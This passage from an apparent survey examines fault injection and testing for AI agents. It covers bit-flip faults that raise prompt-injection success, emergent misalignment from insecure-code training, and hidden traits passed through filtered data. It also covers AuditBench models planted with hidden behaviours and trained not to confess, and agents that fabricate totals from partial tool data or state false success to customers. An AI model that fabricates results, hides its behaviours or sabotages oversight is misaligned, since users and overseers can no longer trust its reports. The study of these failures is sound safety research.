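- Agentic Misalignment, in which the agent has an opportunity to do something harmful.

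AgentDojo was the only benchmark that gave agents several turns, and so a chance to recover. Rubey and colleagues checked its runs for two kinds of error: malformed tool calls, which the tool can't carry out, and token storms, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit.

| Model | Token storms | Malformed calls | Recovery from malformed calls | Task success without and with a fault |
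|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 11.0% | 24.4% | 56.0%, 52.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 61.4% | 25.9% | 51.0%, 57.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 32.0%, 28.4% |

Agents recovered from malformed calls in two ways. Some noticed that the change they wanted had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the call with the tool's required format and found the mistake. No agent recovered from a token storm, but AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action, so the agents could not try again. A system that restarted the model from an undamaged copy might do better.

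The 61.4% figure for Qwen3.8 is hard to interpret because Rubey and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of tool calls and in another as a share of faulted runs. If it were a share of runs, overall success could not exceed 54.5%, even if every other run succeeded, yet they report 57%. They also don't say how often undamaged models made malformed calls. The model's task success rose by six points when it was damaged, probably by chance rather than because of the damage.

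Faults made Qwen3.6, the only model with published figures on token use, produce 38% more output tokens on average across the three benchmarks. Runs with token storms, in which the model repeats itself, accounted for 96% of the extra tokens, although the paper's abstract attributes the increase to recovery. A limit on repetition would be a simple way to detect these runs.

Other failures were much harder to detect. In some runs the model stayed fluent and issued valid commands but made mistakes, such as misreading a number, changing a transaction without justification or reporting a problem to the wrong person. Rubey and colleagues give examples of these silent failures but give no count, so their study doesn't show how common they are.

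On average, random faults changed the success rate of prompt injections by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the model, but a single fault can have a much larger effect. The researchers took one fault that had already led to a successful injection and replayed it in Qwen3.6 across all the AgentDojo tasks. Injections succeeded in 43% of cases, up from 31% without the fault, and in tasks involving the messaging service Slack the rate rose from 57% to 92%. The agent completed 58% of its proper tasks, compared with 56% without the fault, so a test of ordinary performance would not have revealed the problem. Because the researchers selected the fault for its bad effect, the result shows that such faults exist but doesn't measure how often they occur.

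The results for harmful actions are weaker. In Agentic Misalignment, faults raised Qwen3.6's rate from 33.3% to 42.2%, but lowered Qwen3.8's from 5.6% to 3.4% and Granite's from 5.6% to 4.5%. The rates without faults correspond to 6, 1 and 1 out of 18, which suggests very few runs. With samples that small, chance could easily explain all three changes. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

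These experiments measure how well a model tolerates damaged hardware, which accounts for a small part of AI failures. On HomeBench, Qwen3.6 got 24.4% of its answers wrong with no fault and 28.6% wrong when every run had a damaged weight. In service, very few runs would have a damaged weight, so nearly all wrong answers would come from models with undamaged weights. Researchers can't find the causes of those errors by flipping bits.

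## Why learned behaviour has no component fault model

To inject the causes of wrong answers in an undamaged network, a tester would need a list of the ways learned behavior can go wrong, comparable to the list of bits that can flip. Engineers can write such a list for a component when four conditions hold:

- The system has separable parts, and somebody knows what each part does.
- Each part can fail in only a limited number of ways.
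- Each kind of failure has a known rate, or at least limited effects.
- A specification defines what counts as a failure.

A resistor meets all four. One labelled 1,000 ohms ± 5% should measure between 950 and 1,050 ohms. It can fail by breaking the circuit, shorting it or drifting out of tolerance. A handbook gives its failure rate, and a designer can calculate what each failure would do to the rest of the circuit. The table compares the resistor with a conventional program and a trained network.

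| Condition | Resistor | Conventional program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with known functions | Yes | Mostly, because programmers name and document them | Weights and layers, whose roles are mostly unknown |
| Limited ways to fail | Yes | At its interfaces, but there is no full list of coding mistakes | No list for learned behavior |
| Known rate or limited effects | Both | No rate; some limits, such as memory protection | No rate; a training defect can affect unrelated tasks |
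| Specification | Resistance and tolerance | Often written, rarely complete | Mostly examples and general aims |

A program's possible faults are harder to list than a resistor's, which is one reason people testing Windows drivers and POSIX functions injected bad values at interfaces instead of trying to list every coding mistake. A neural network's faults are even harder to list because nobody assigns individual weights a job. Training adjusts the weights together to reduce errors on examples, and one weight may contribute to thousands of unrelated answers.

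*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists "non-separability of particular system behaviour" and "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the obstacles to verifying AI systems. In one of its examples, a car must detect every pedestrian, so a full specification would have to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair.

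Whether a specification is missing depends partly on the task, though. The same document cites existing standards for sensors that detect people, which define the function more narrowly by requiring a certain number of pixels or measurement samples to return a value within a stated tolerance. Testers can apply that definition to a network as they would to any other technology.

Agents are harder to specify. *FLARE*, a 2026 paper on testing multi-agent systems, reports that developers scatter the definition of what each agent should do across prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files. It also found no earlier work that formally describes the range of behavior such a system can produce. A tester who injects a fault into such a system may not know which responses should count as a pass.

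### Failure rates depend on the inputs

A network's wrong answers are systematic failures, because the same weights fail again on the same input. Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so an answer may be right on one run and wrong on the next. But the weights and the prompt determine those probabilities, so the model does not become more likely to fail on that prompt as it ages.

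A failure rate therefore exists only for a particular mix of inputs:

failure rate = Σ P(x) × f(x)

P(x) is how often input x occurs in service, and f(x) is the probability that the model fails on it. Suppose a model misreads 1% of typed address labels and 20% of handwritten ones. A courier with 5% handwritten labels would see a failure rate of about 2%, while one with 50% would see 10.5%. Both couriers use the same weights, so the failure rate depends on the mix of labels as well as the model.

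A resistor's failure rate also depends on its conditions, but engineers can adjust the rate for a few measurable ones, such as temperature and voltage. For a language model, the condition is the entire text of the prompt. In the mailing-list exchange on IEC 61508, Olwen similarly argued that the reliability of ordinary software has no meaning without rigorous modeling of where its inputs come from and where its outputs go.

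### A narrow defect with broad effects

Engineers can manage without exact rates if they know how far the effects of a fault can spread. Betley and colleagues found that a defect in a model's training data for coding can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They called this effect of training on a narrow task emergent misalignment. An analyst conducting an FMEA might miss it by expecting the defect to harm only coding.

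*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the experiment by Betley and colleagues and repeats part of it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, or trained them a little further, on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code.

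GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%. The answers ranged from misogyny to an intent to destroy humanity. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers only 4.7% of the time. Drake and Eberstadt measured 6.6% when they repeated that run (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%). In their main experiments, on a related general-purpose model, training on secure answers to the same requests produced almost no misalignment.

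In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight domains besides insecure code, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused broad misalignment. Matching sets of correct advice did not. After training on wrong car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers also produced the effect in another model through reinforcement learning, using only a score that rewarded wrong answers.

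A second experiment suggests that inspecting the training data may not reveal the defect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how GPT-4.1, after being fine-tuned on the insecure code, generated sequences of numbers. All sequences containing a number with negative associations, such as 666, were removed, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned.

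The spread has limits. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but no broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found that the training method also matters. When they trained the general-purpose model on the insecure code using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they updated all of its weights on the same data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that the effect varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict which answers will become misaligned.

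These experiments show that an analyst who lists "insecure code in the training data" as a failure mode can't yet fill in the effect column with any confidence, though Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that analysts may one day be able to predict some of the effects. Because the experiments changed many weights by changing the training data, they do not show that damage to one weight spreads in the same way.

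### Safety standards for AI

Standards committees have responded by covering hazards that arise when no component has failed, as ISO 21448 does for road vehicles. Engineers list triggering conditions, such as a low sun that makes a camera miss a pedestrian, and test the car under each. The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not hazardous. Because some scenarios are unknown, engineers cannot treat their list as complete, and the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

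*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to cars with AI components. It covers systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies", meaning outputs that are not good enough for safety. An ISO draft included sections on fault models, classes of root cause, and safety analysis based on test results. Manufacturers use the document to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, which is different from showing that they have listed every fault. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

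TR 5469, the report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, applies to all industries. Its method starts with a hazard analysis, then checks whether the test data include every hazardous scenario and its reasonable variations, are large and diverse enough, and give stable results. These checks are useful, but if the hazard analysis omits a scenario, the test data may omit it too. TR 5469 acknowledges that the analysis may be incomplete, and recommends real-world tests partly to find hazards that nobody has identified.

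ISO and IEC are developing a more detailed series, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says the series has the same scope as the original document. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains application examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

TR 5469 also includes a version of FMEA for the process of training a model. This is more promising than an FMEA of the network itself, because each training step has a known purpose. A team can ask what happens if somebody collects the wrong images, labels them wrongly or stops training too early. But the team can't be sure its list of failures is complete. The two hospital teams that analyzed the same process listed mostly different failures, even though they knew more about the effects of a missed dose on a patient than a training team knows about the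 effects of a mistake on a model.

### Lists of training defects

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) collected defects from real projects for *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and programmers' questions, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. They sorted the defects into 92 specific types, such as a badly chosen training setting or unbalanced training data.

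Their list was still growing when they stopped reading documents. They stopped after a round that produced no new broad categories, but the 48 relevant documents in that round still produced 13 new specific types. The interviews then added 27 more, partly because people rarely ask on programming forums about problems that arise during training. In a later survey of 21 other developers, at least half had encountered 13 of the 15 categories they were asked about. This confirms that the listed defects are common, but a survey about listed categories can't show how many are missing.

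Mutation testing uses such a list. A tester plants small defects in a program, called mutants, and checks how many the test data can reveal. *DeepMutation* (2018) applied this to neural networks by altering the training data, the training program or the finished network. A later tool, DeepCrime, changes only the training data and program, then trains a network with the defect in place. For example, it might lower the learning rate or substitute a different loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimize. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) describes DeepCrime as the only publicly available tool that plants defects before training, and notes that its mutations come from studies of real defects.

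According to *DeepMetis* (2021), DeepCrime's developers proposed 35 kinds of mutation and implemented 24. They calculate the overall score as the average across all kinds, so a rare defect counts as much as a common one. Coverage estimates have the same problem when testers select every fault equally often.

*TensorMutation* (2026) gives some idea of how well these mutations match real defects. It compared 11 of them with 67 defective programs from earlier work. In 54 of the programs, or 81%, at least one defect was of a type that the mutations imitate. A program may contain several defects, so the mutations do not necessarily imitate every defect in those 54. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) notes that DeepCrime injects only one defect at a time, though a tester could apply it repeatedly.

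The comparison also provides little information about training data. *TensorMutation* cites a survey that found 16 published sets of real faults, all but one of which concern the program. A list of program defects would not have included the insecure-code experiment, because the training program worked correctly.

### Lists of observed agent failures

Another approach is to watch agents fail and classify what happened. Cemri and colleagues did this for multi-agent systems in 2025. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests using MAST as a coverage target. A tester would take a correct message from a successful run, alter it to imitate each failure mode, and check whether the system detects the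 error. The tester could also replay failures from earlier runs.

Tests that cover all 14 of MAST's modes could still miss other failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their information private, and found failure modes with no counterpart in MAST. It also found that three of MAST's modes, including loss of the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. MAST's list therefore depends on which systems the researchers studied.

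*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs into 11 categories and 26 more specific types, then drew smaller samples to see how many of those categories and types each one contained.

| Failed runs sampled | Specific types found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Fifty runs were enough to find all 11 categories, so the broad outline seems stable for these systems. The last row is 100% by definition, however, because the researchers built the taxonomy from those same runs. Even the full set can't rule out rare types of failure, one of which may be the most harmful. By the sample-size formula used earlier for coverage, if a type never appeared in 3,211 independent failures, a tester could be 95% confident only that it accounts for fewer than about one in 1,070.

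The labels are also uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, used several language models to identify the causes of failures. The models sometimes disagreed even when they had the same information and definitions. The number of failure types a test suite is counted as covering could therefore depend on which model classifies the failures.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

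Even if nobody can list a model's flaws, a tester can plant some and measure how many an audit finds. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted flaws for *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, in four models. Two of the four learned the behavior from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other two from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess.

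The auditor was an AI agent that could question each model, sometimes with an extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behavior, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Tools available to the auditor | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a method that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
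| Chat, plus summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Some extra tools made the auditor worse at finding some planted flaws. With conversation summaries, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but detected a planted behavior related to animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Without the planted flaws, nobody would have known that giving the auditor more information could reduce its success.

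These detection rates may not apply to flaws that arise by accident, because the same 14 behaviors were much easier to find when the researchers planted them through documents than through conversations. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in about 85% of audits of models that had learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58%, so its average for models that had learned from conversations must have been about 31%.

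The difference matters to anyone using the results to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose an audit with this tool finds six flaws that nobody planted. There are probably about seven in total if the tool finds 85% of such flaws, and about 19 if it finds 31%. Researchers do not yet know which planted behaviors best resemble the flaws that remain after a company has trained and tested a model. Natella faced the same question with injected software bugs, but could at least choose places in the code where ordinary tests were likely to miss them.

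The scoring is also generous. An auditor that reports nine flaws that don't exist and one that does gets full marks, and every model in the set has a planted flaw. An audit of a real model would also need the auditor's false-alarm rate, measured on models with no planted flaw.

### Looking for parts inside the network

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, may eventually provide the missing list of components. One of the best examples so far is their work on emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler signals called features. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had increased after the harmful fine-tuning, then artificially strengthened each one. Ten of them controlled misalignment most strongly.

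The researchers called the most influential feature "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models, where strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A tester could inject this kind of fault, which would resemble a training defect more closely than a flipped bit does.

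But the method starts from a known failure. Wang and colleagues chose a behavior and a way to measure it, then searched for the features that control it. Their result covers ten features and leaves out what the other two million do when they go wrong. Vetter and colleagues' results make the finding more credible, but they concern the same failure.

A feature's role can also change with circumstances. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona, its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering it in random directions had no such effect. Sparse autoencoders, which extract features, also gave the auditing agent in *AuditBench* little benefit on any type of model.

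### Faults at the interface

Testers may not need to know what is inside the neural network. Ballista's developers read no source code, yet they found functions that could crash whole operating systems. An AI agent also has interfaces, where it exchanges messages with tools and other agents. A message can be late, missing or wrong whatever the network does internally. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injects faults into the messages between agents because a tester can control and repeat those faults.

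This works well for faults that reach the model from outside, and it also works for the model's own mistakes if its output is simple enough. Suppose a neural network controlled the heater in the solvent tank. Its output could only be on or off, so the only dangerous failure would be leaving the heater on too long, and the cut-out at 75 °C would handle that whatever the cause. TR 5469 describes similar arrangements, in which a conventional monitor overrides an AI system to prevent an unsafe action.

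The approach becomes less useful as the output becomes more complex. If a model writes a letter to a patient, "wrong value" covers every possible mistake in it and doesn't help the tester choose which to inject. An agent's tool calls are somewhere in between. When the clinic's agent cancels an appointment, a simple program can check that the date is valid and the patient exists, but not whether the agent has picked the right patient.

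## Injecting tool faults into AI agents

Researchers asked an AI agent for the total revenue in a set of records. The tool that read the records returned only half the rows, with no error message. The agent added up the rows it had and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately cut short the data an agent needed to calculate a total. They call it a fabrication when the agent asserts a wrong or unsupported result as fact, such as a total based on the incomplete data. An agent that reports missing rows also fails to give the total, but they call this an honest failure, because somebody can then look for the rest of the data.

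### A layer between the agent and its tools

To inject a tool fault, a tester puts a layer of software between the agent and its tools. The layer checks every tool call against a rule such as "the first attempt to read the sales records". If the call matches, the layer either returns an error message or runs the tool and alters the result. Otherwise, it forwards the call and returns the result unchanged. Testers can usually do this without changing the agent or the tools, so they can test many models with the same fault in the same task.

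The tester also decides how long the fault lasts. An agent can get past a transient fault, which soon clears, by calling the tool again, but with a permanent fault it has to get the data another way or report that it can't finish. The tester should also run each task without a fault, because some agents would have failed it anyway.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark built around these choices. Its faults are either explicit, such as a "404" error, or implicit, where the result has the right format but the wrong content. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the benchmark's 400 tasks.

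| Fault | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Explicit, transient | 49% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27% |
| Implicit, transient | 5.75% |
| Implicit, permanent | 6% |

A transient fault in ToolMaze affects only the first call, so an agent that repeats the call gets the correct data. Sonnet completed about half of the tasks when such a fault came with an error message, but only about one in 17 when it didn't.

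Agents choose their own tool calls, so a fault aimed at a particular tool may never fire. Hardware testers have the same problem when they flip a bit that the program never reads. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) aimed two kinds of fault at tools in each task's reference solution, but they fired in only 71% and 74% of trials. Kraishan leaves out the trials in which no fault fired, so the results for those two faults cover only trials in which the agent chose to use the affected tool. ToolMaze reduces the problem by attaching the fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so that whichever one the agent calls first fails.

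### Which faults lead to fabrication

Kaynar and colleagues used real files, databases and a local web server, so some of their faults were genuine, such as a "permission denied" error produced by locking a file in the operating system. They wrote 30 tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative way to reach it, and tested four models on them with nine kinds of fault.

Two AI graders first classified a sample of 216 runs by the agent's behavior, such as retrying endlessly or drifting to a different question, but they chose the same category for only 67% of the runs. When they instead compared each final answer with the known one and chose between correct, fabricated and honest failure, they agreed on 94% of the same runs.

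Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, fabricated in 17.3% and failed honestly in 37.1%. The table breaks these results down by fault. Its last column gives the honest-failure share (honest failures divided by all failures), which is the counterpart of the safe failure fraction in hardware.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Honest-failure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
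| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 37% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 63% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 84% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 63% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 67% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 80% |
| Command ends with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 75% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 73% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 86% |

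Partial data was the only fault for which the agents fabricated more often than they failed honestly. Permission denials mostly led to honest failure, partly because the agents could rarely succeed after the researchers blocked the obvious repair, changing the file's permissions. The agents still fabricated in 15.3% of these runs, about as often as with timeouts or malformed output.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. In their data, fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. Most of the variation must therefore come from something else, such as the task or chance.

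The 38.3% figure for partial data may understate the effect of incomplete data. In 84 of the 307 runs in which this fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If every fabrication occurred in the other 223 runs, the rate among those would be about 56%. But some of the fabrications may have been unrelated to the fault. The researchers also ran every task without a fault, but they don't report how often the agents fabricated in those runs.

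### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that, with persistent faults, agents fabricated answers less often in runs with more retries. They did so in 20.7% of the runs in which they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% of those in which they retried it three or more times.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of retrying. Partial data arrives without an error, so the agent sees no failure to retry, and runs with partial data raise the first group's fabrication rate. Among runs with a permission or login error, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

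A better explanation is what Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid on first reading and bases its answer on it. A tool returned partial or malformed data in 609 runs. In 554 of them, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Repeating the call would probably not have helped much, because the faults persisted across calls. To detect the fault, the agent needed to check the result against another source.

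The researchers then tested whether the content of the result was responsible. On 27 tasks, they kept the fault's injection point, tool and persistence the same and varied only what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

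When the tool denied access instead of returning partial data, the agents gave more correct answers and fewer fabricated ones, presumably because the denial made it clear that they had to look elsewhere. The share of honest failures hardly changed. This is the study's best evidence for silent ingestion, because the fault was otherwise identical. The difference in fabrication was small for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a denial.

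### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

Kraishan measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the agent noticed. The study ran 1,920 trials across six models, using 24 tasks from a public benchmark in which agents book travel, manage files and place trades in simulated environments.

Each fault fired once and was either a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a silently corrupted value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. An AI grader read what the agent wrote after the affected call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The grader wasn't told whether the trial contained a fault.

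| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a run without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, the agents treated explicit errors as problems in 91.3% of trials. They reported a problem in 58.8% of trials with corrupted values, but also in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked normally. The corruption therefore raised the rate by only 32 percentage points, and the agents may have caught fewer than half of the corruptions. The 58.8% estimate is also imprecise because there were only 24 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 71%.

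Kraishan's grader had the same difficulty with detailed categories as the graders in Kaynar and colleagues' study. At first it had to distinguish agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that noticed something odd and explained it away, and it disagreed with a human on 32 of 100 sampled trials. When the only question was whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, they agreed on 86% of the trials that both had labeled. An agent that noticed the fault but wrote nothing about it still counts as not having noticed.

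Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of the environment after a run with a fault to its final state after the same model did the same task without one. But even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. A tester who expected a perfect match would conclude that a timeout had spoiled about 40% of the tasks. Compared with the 63.3% baseline, only the missing tool clearly lowered the match rate. Kraishan attributes this to the missing tool being the only fault that a retry can't fix, but also says that every fault fires once and later calls behave normally, so it is unclear how long the tool was missing.

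Corrupted values look almost harmless by this measure because it covers only what the agent did to the environment. If an agent reads the wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the account is still in the right state, but the user has the wrong number. Kaynar and colleagues' method would count that as a fabrication. A test of silent faults therefore has to check the agent's answer as well as its actions.

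### Faults drawn from bug reports

Average results across faults depend on how often the tester injects each kind, as coverage estimates do. Kaynar and colleagues and Kraishan each chose their own mix of faults. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues based theirs on reports of real problems. They collected discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to tools. GPT-4o then classified 57,240 threads, about a quarter of which described a failure.

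In the resulting fault profile, 71% of faults are explicit errors, 19% are silently wrong or invalid content, and 10% are delays or missing responses. Across all types, 91% of faults are permanent. The profile reflects how often people report each kind of fault, which may differ from how often each kind occurs, because people are more likely to report a fault that keeps recurring than one that disappears. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat the profile as a stress test.

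The experiment covered 25 tasks on two models with three agent frameworks, the software that runs the loop of model and tool calls. Of the 1,350 runs, 450 used the fault-injection layer with the fault profile, 450 used the layer without faults, and 450 did not use the layer. An AI judge gave task completion an average score of 8.08 out of 10 without faults and 3.23 with them. Runs that crashed or timed out scored zero, but the average fell almost as much, from 8.26 to 3.53, on tasks that the agents finished both with and without faults.

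The design makes a large fall likely. The layer selects a fault at the agent's first tool call, and a permanent fault then affects every later call to every tool. With the most common fault, a permanent explicit error, the agent had no working tool for the entire task, so even excellent error handling could not have retrieved the data.

The scores also don't distinguish safe failures from dangerous ones. In one run, an agent explained that it couldn't reach a map search tool and offered to try a different approach. It scored zero on every measure. Another agent was supposed to use a unit converter but did the conversions from memory, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. It received no fault because it never called a tool. In all, 55 of the 450 runs received no fault, and without them the completion score would fall by 67% instead of 60%. ToolMaze, by contrast, counts an agent as successful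 if it stops gracefully when no alternative exists.

The agents' behavior also changed the mix of faults. Permanent incorrect output made up 12.5% of the profile but 28.9% of the faults the layer injected. Agents that received plausible but wrong results kept calling tools, and each new call added another fault. Agents that received error messages made fewer calls. The profile also omits truncated or partial results, which caused the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' experiments.

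### Whether the agent could have known

An agent that repeats a false value may have ignored evidence against it, or may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test can show that the agent ignored evidence only if valid counterevidence was visible before the agent first used the value. The paper calls this requirement evidential validity.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to change a flight, and the booking tool reports success although the tester has blocked the change. The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation. One agent tells the customer that the flight has changed before looking up the reservation, when it has no evidence to the contrary. Another looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight details, and makes the same false statement despite this evidence.

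He and colleagues injected this fault in simulated airline tasks. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report of success. The table divides those 101 runs by when the agent saw the unchanged reservation.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before it first used the false report | 17 |
| Afterward | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Evidence reached the agent in 44 of the 101 runs, but it arrived in time in only 17. In the other 84 runs, the agents showed a different weakness by relying on the report without checking first. The researchers had confirmed for each test case that an agent could find the evidence in time using its normal tools, so an agent that never saw it had not looked.

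Late evidence still helped somewhat. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation afterward, 26 no longer endorsed the false claim at the end of the run. Of the 17 that saw it first, 14 still endorsed the claim. But a correction doesn't undo what a customer may have done in the meantime, such as canceling a hotel. He and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether an agent avoided the error, later corrected its statement, and repaired any damage.

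In another experiment, the researchers moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight. The agents accepted the impossible date in all 149 runs, even though both dates were in the same tool result. For this fault, a high error rate does show that the agents overlooked evidence they had.

Identifying these events by hand is slow, and AI judges were not yet a good substitute. Across 88 runs, the most accurate judge found the exact step at which the agent first relied on the false value only 45 times. Another judge wrongly flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent received a fault but did not rely on it.

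### Remedies

Kaynar and colleagues reran their experiments with several changes to the agent. The table compares fabrication across all faults with fabrication on partial data alone.

| Change | Correct, all faults | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Instruction to be honest about missing data | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor, with a final check by code only | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
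| Monitor, with a final check by code and an AI model | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| No written reasoning before each action | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |

The honesty instruction was to report when data was unavailable and never to invent a value. It cut fabrication after permission denials from 15% to 6%, but had no effect when the data was partial. An agent that hasn't noticed missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies.

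The monitor is a second, stronger AI model that starts supervising the agent after an error appears. When the agent submits its answer, a program checks whether any of the main values in it came from a tool, and recalculates simple totals from the rows the agent retrieved. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer. In the full version, an AI model also checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one it was given.

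Checking answers with code worked better than using an AI model to judge whether they were fabricated. An early version of the monitor used a model and rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. But the code can't detect missing rows. The $32,000 total would pass because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. The monitor also starts supervising only after a visible error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data.

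The monitor's overall benefit may be smaller in ordinary use. Its instructions listed the kinds of fault in the experiment and the best response to each, but a real fault may not be on the list. It was also a stronger model than any of the agents, and it made an average of 6.4 supervisory calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps.

Kraishan tested two versions of one model with and without a general instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected. The instruction did not help. The models treated corrupted values as problems in 59.6% of trials with it and 60.6% without it.

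Zhu and colleagues had more success with a "failure-aware" prompt, although they describe recovery as a bottleneck that prompting does not address. With implicit transient faults, the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate from 5.75% to 27.75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6.75% to 43.25%. On tasks with no fault, both models did almost as well with the prompt as without it. Kraishan used different wording, tasks and models, any of which could explain the different results.

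Asking an agent to reflect on its mistakes may not help it recover from tool faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and changed data formats into simulated office and shopping tasks. Simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), while agents that also wrote a critique of their failed attempts recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. This kind of reflection also depends on the agent knowing that it failed, so it offers little protection against silent failures.

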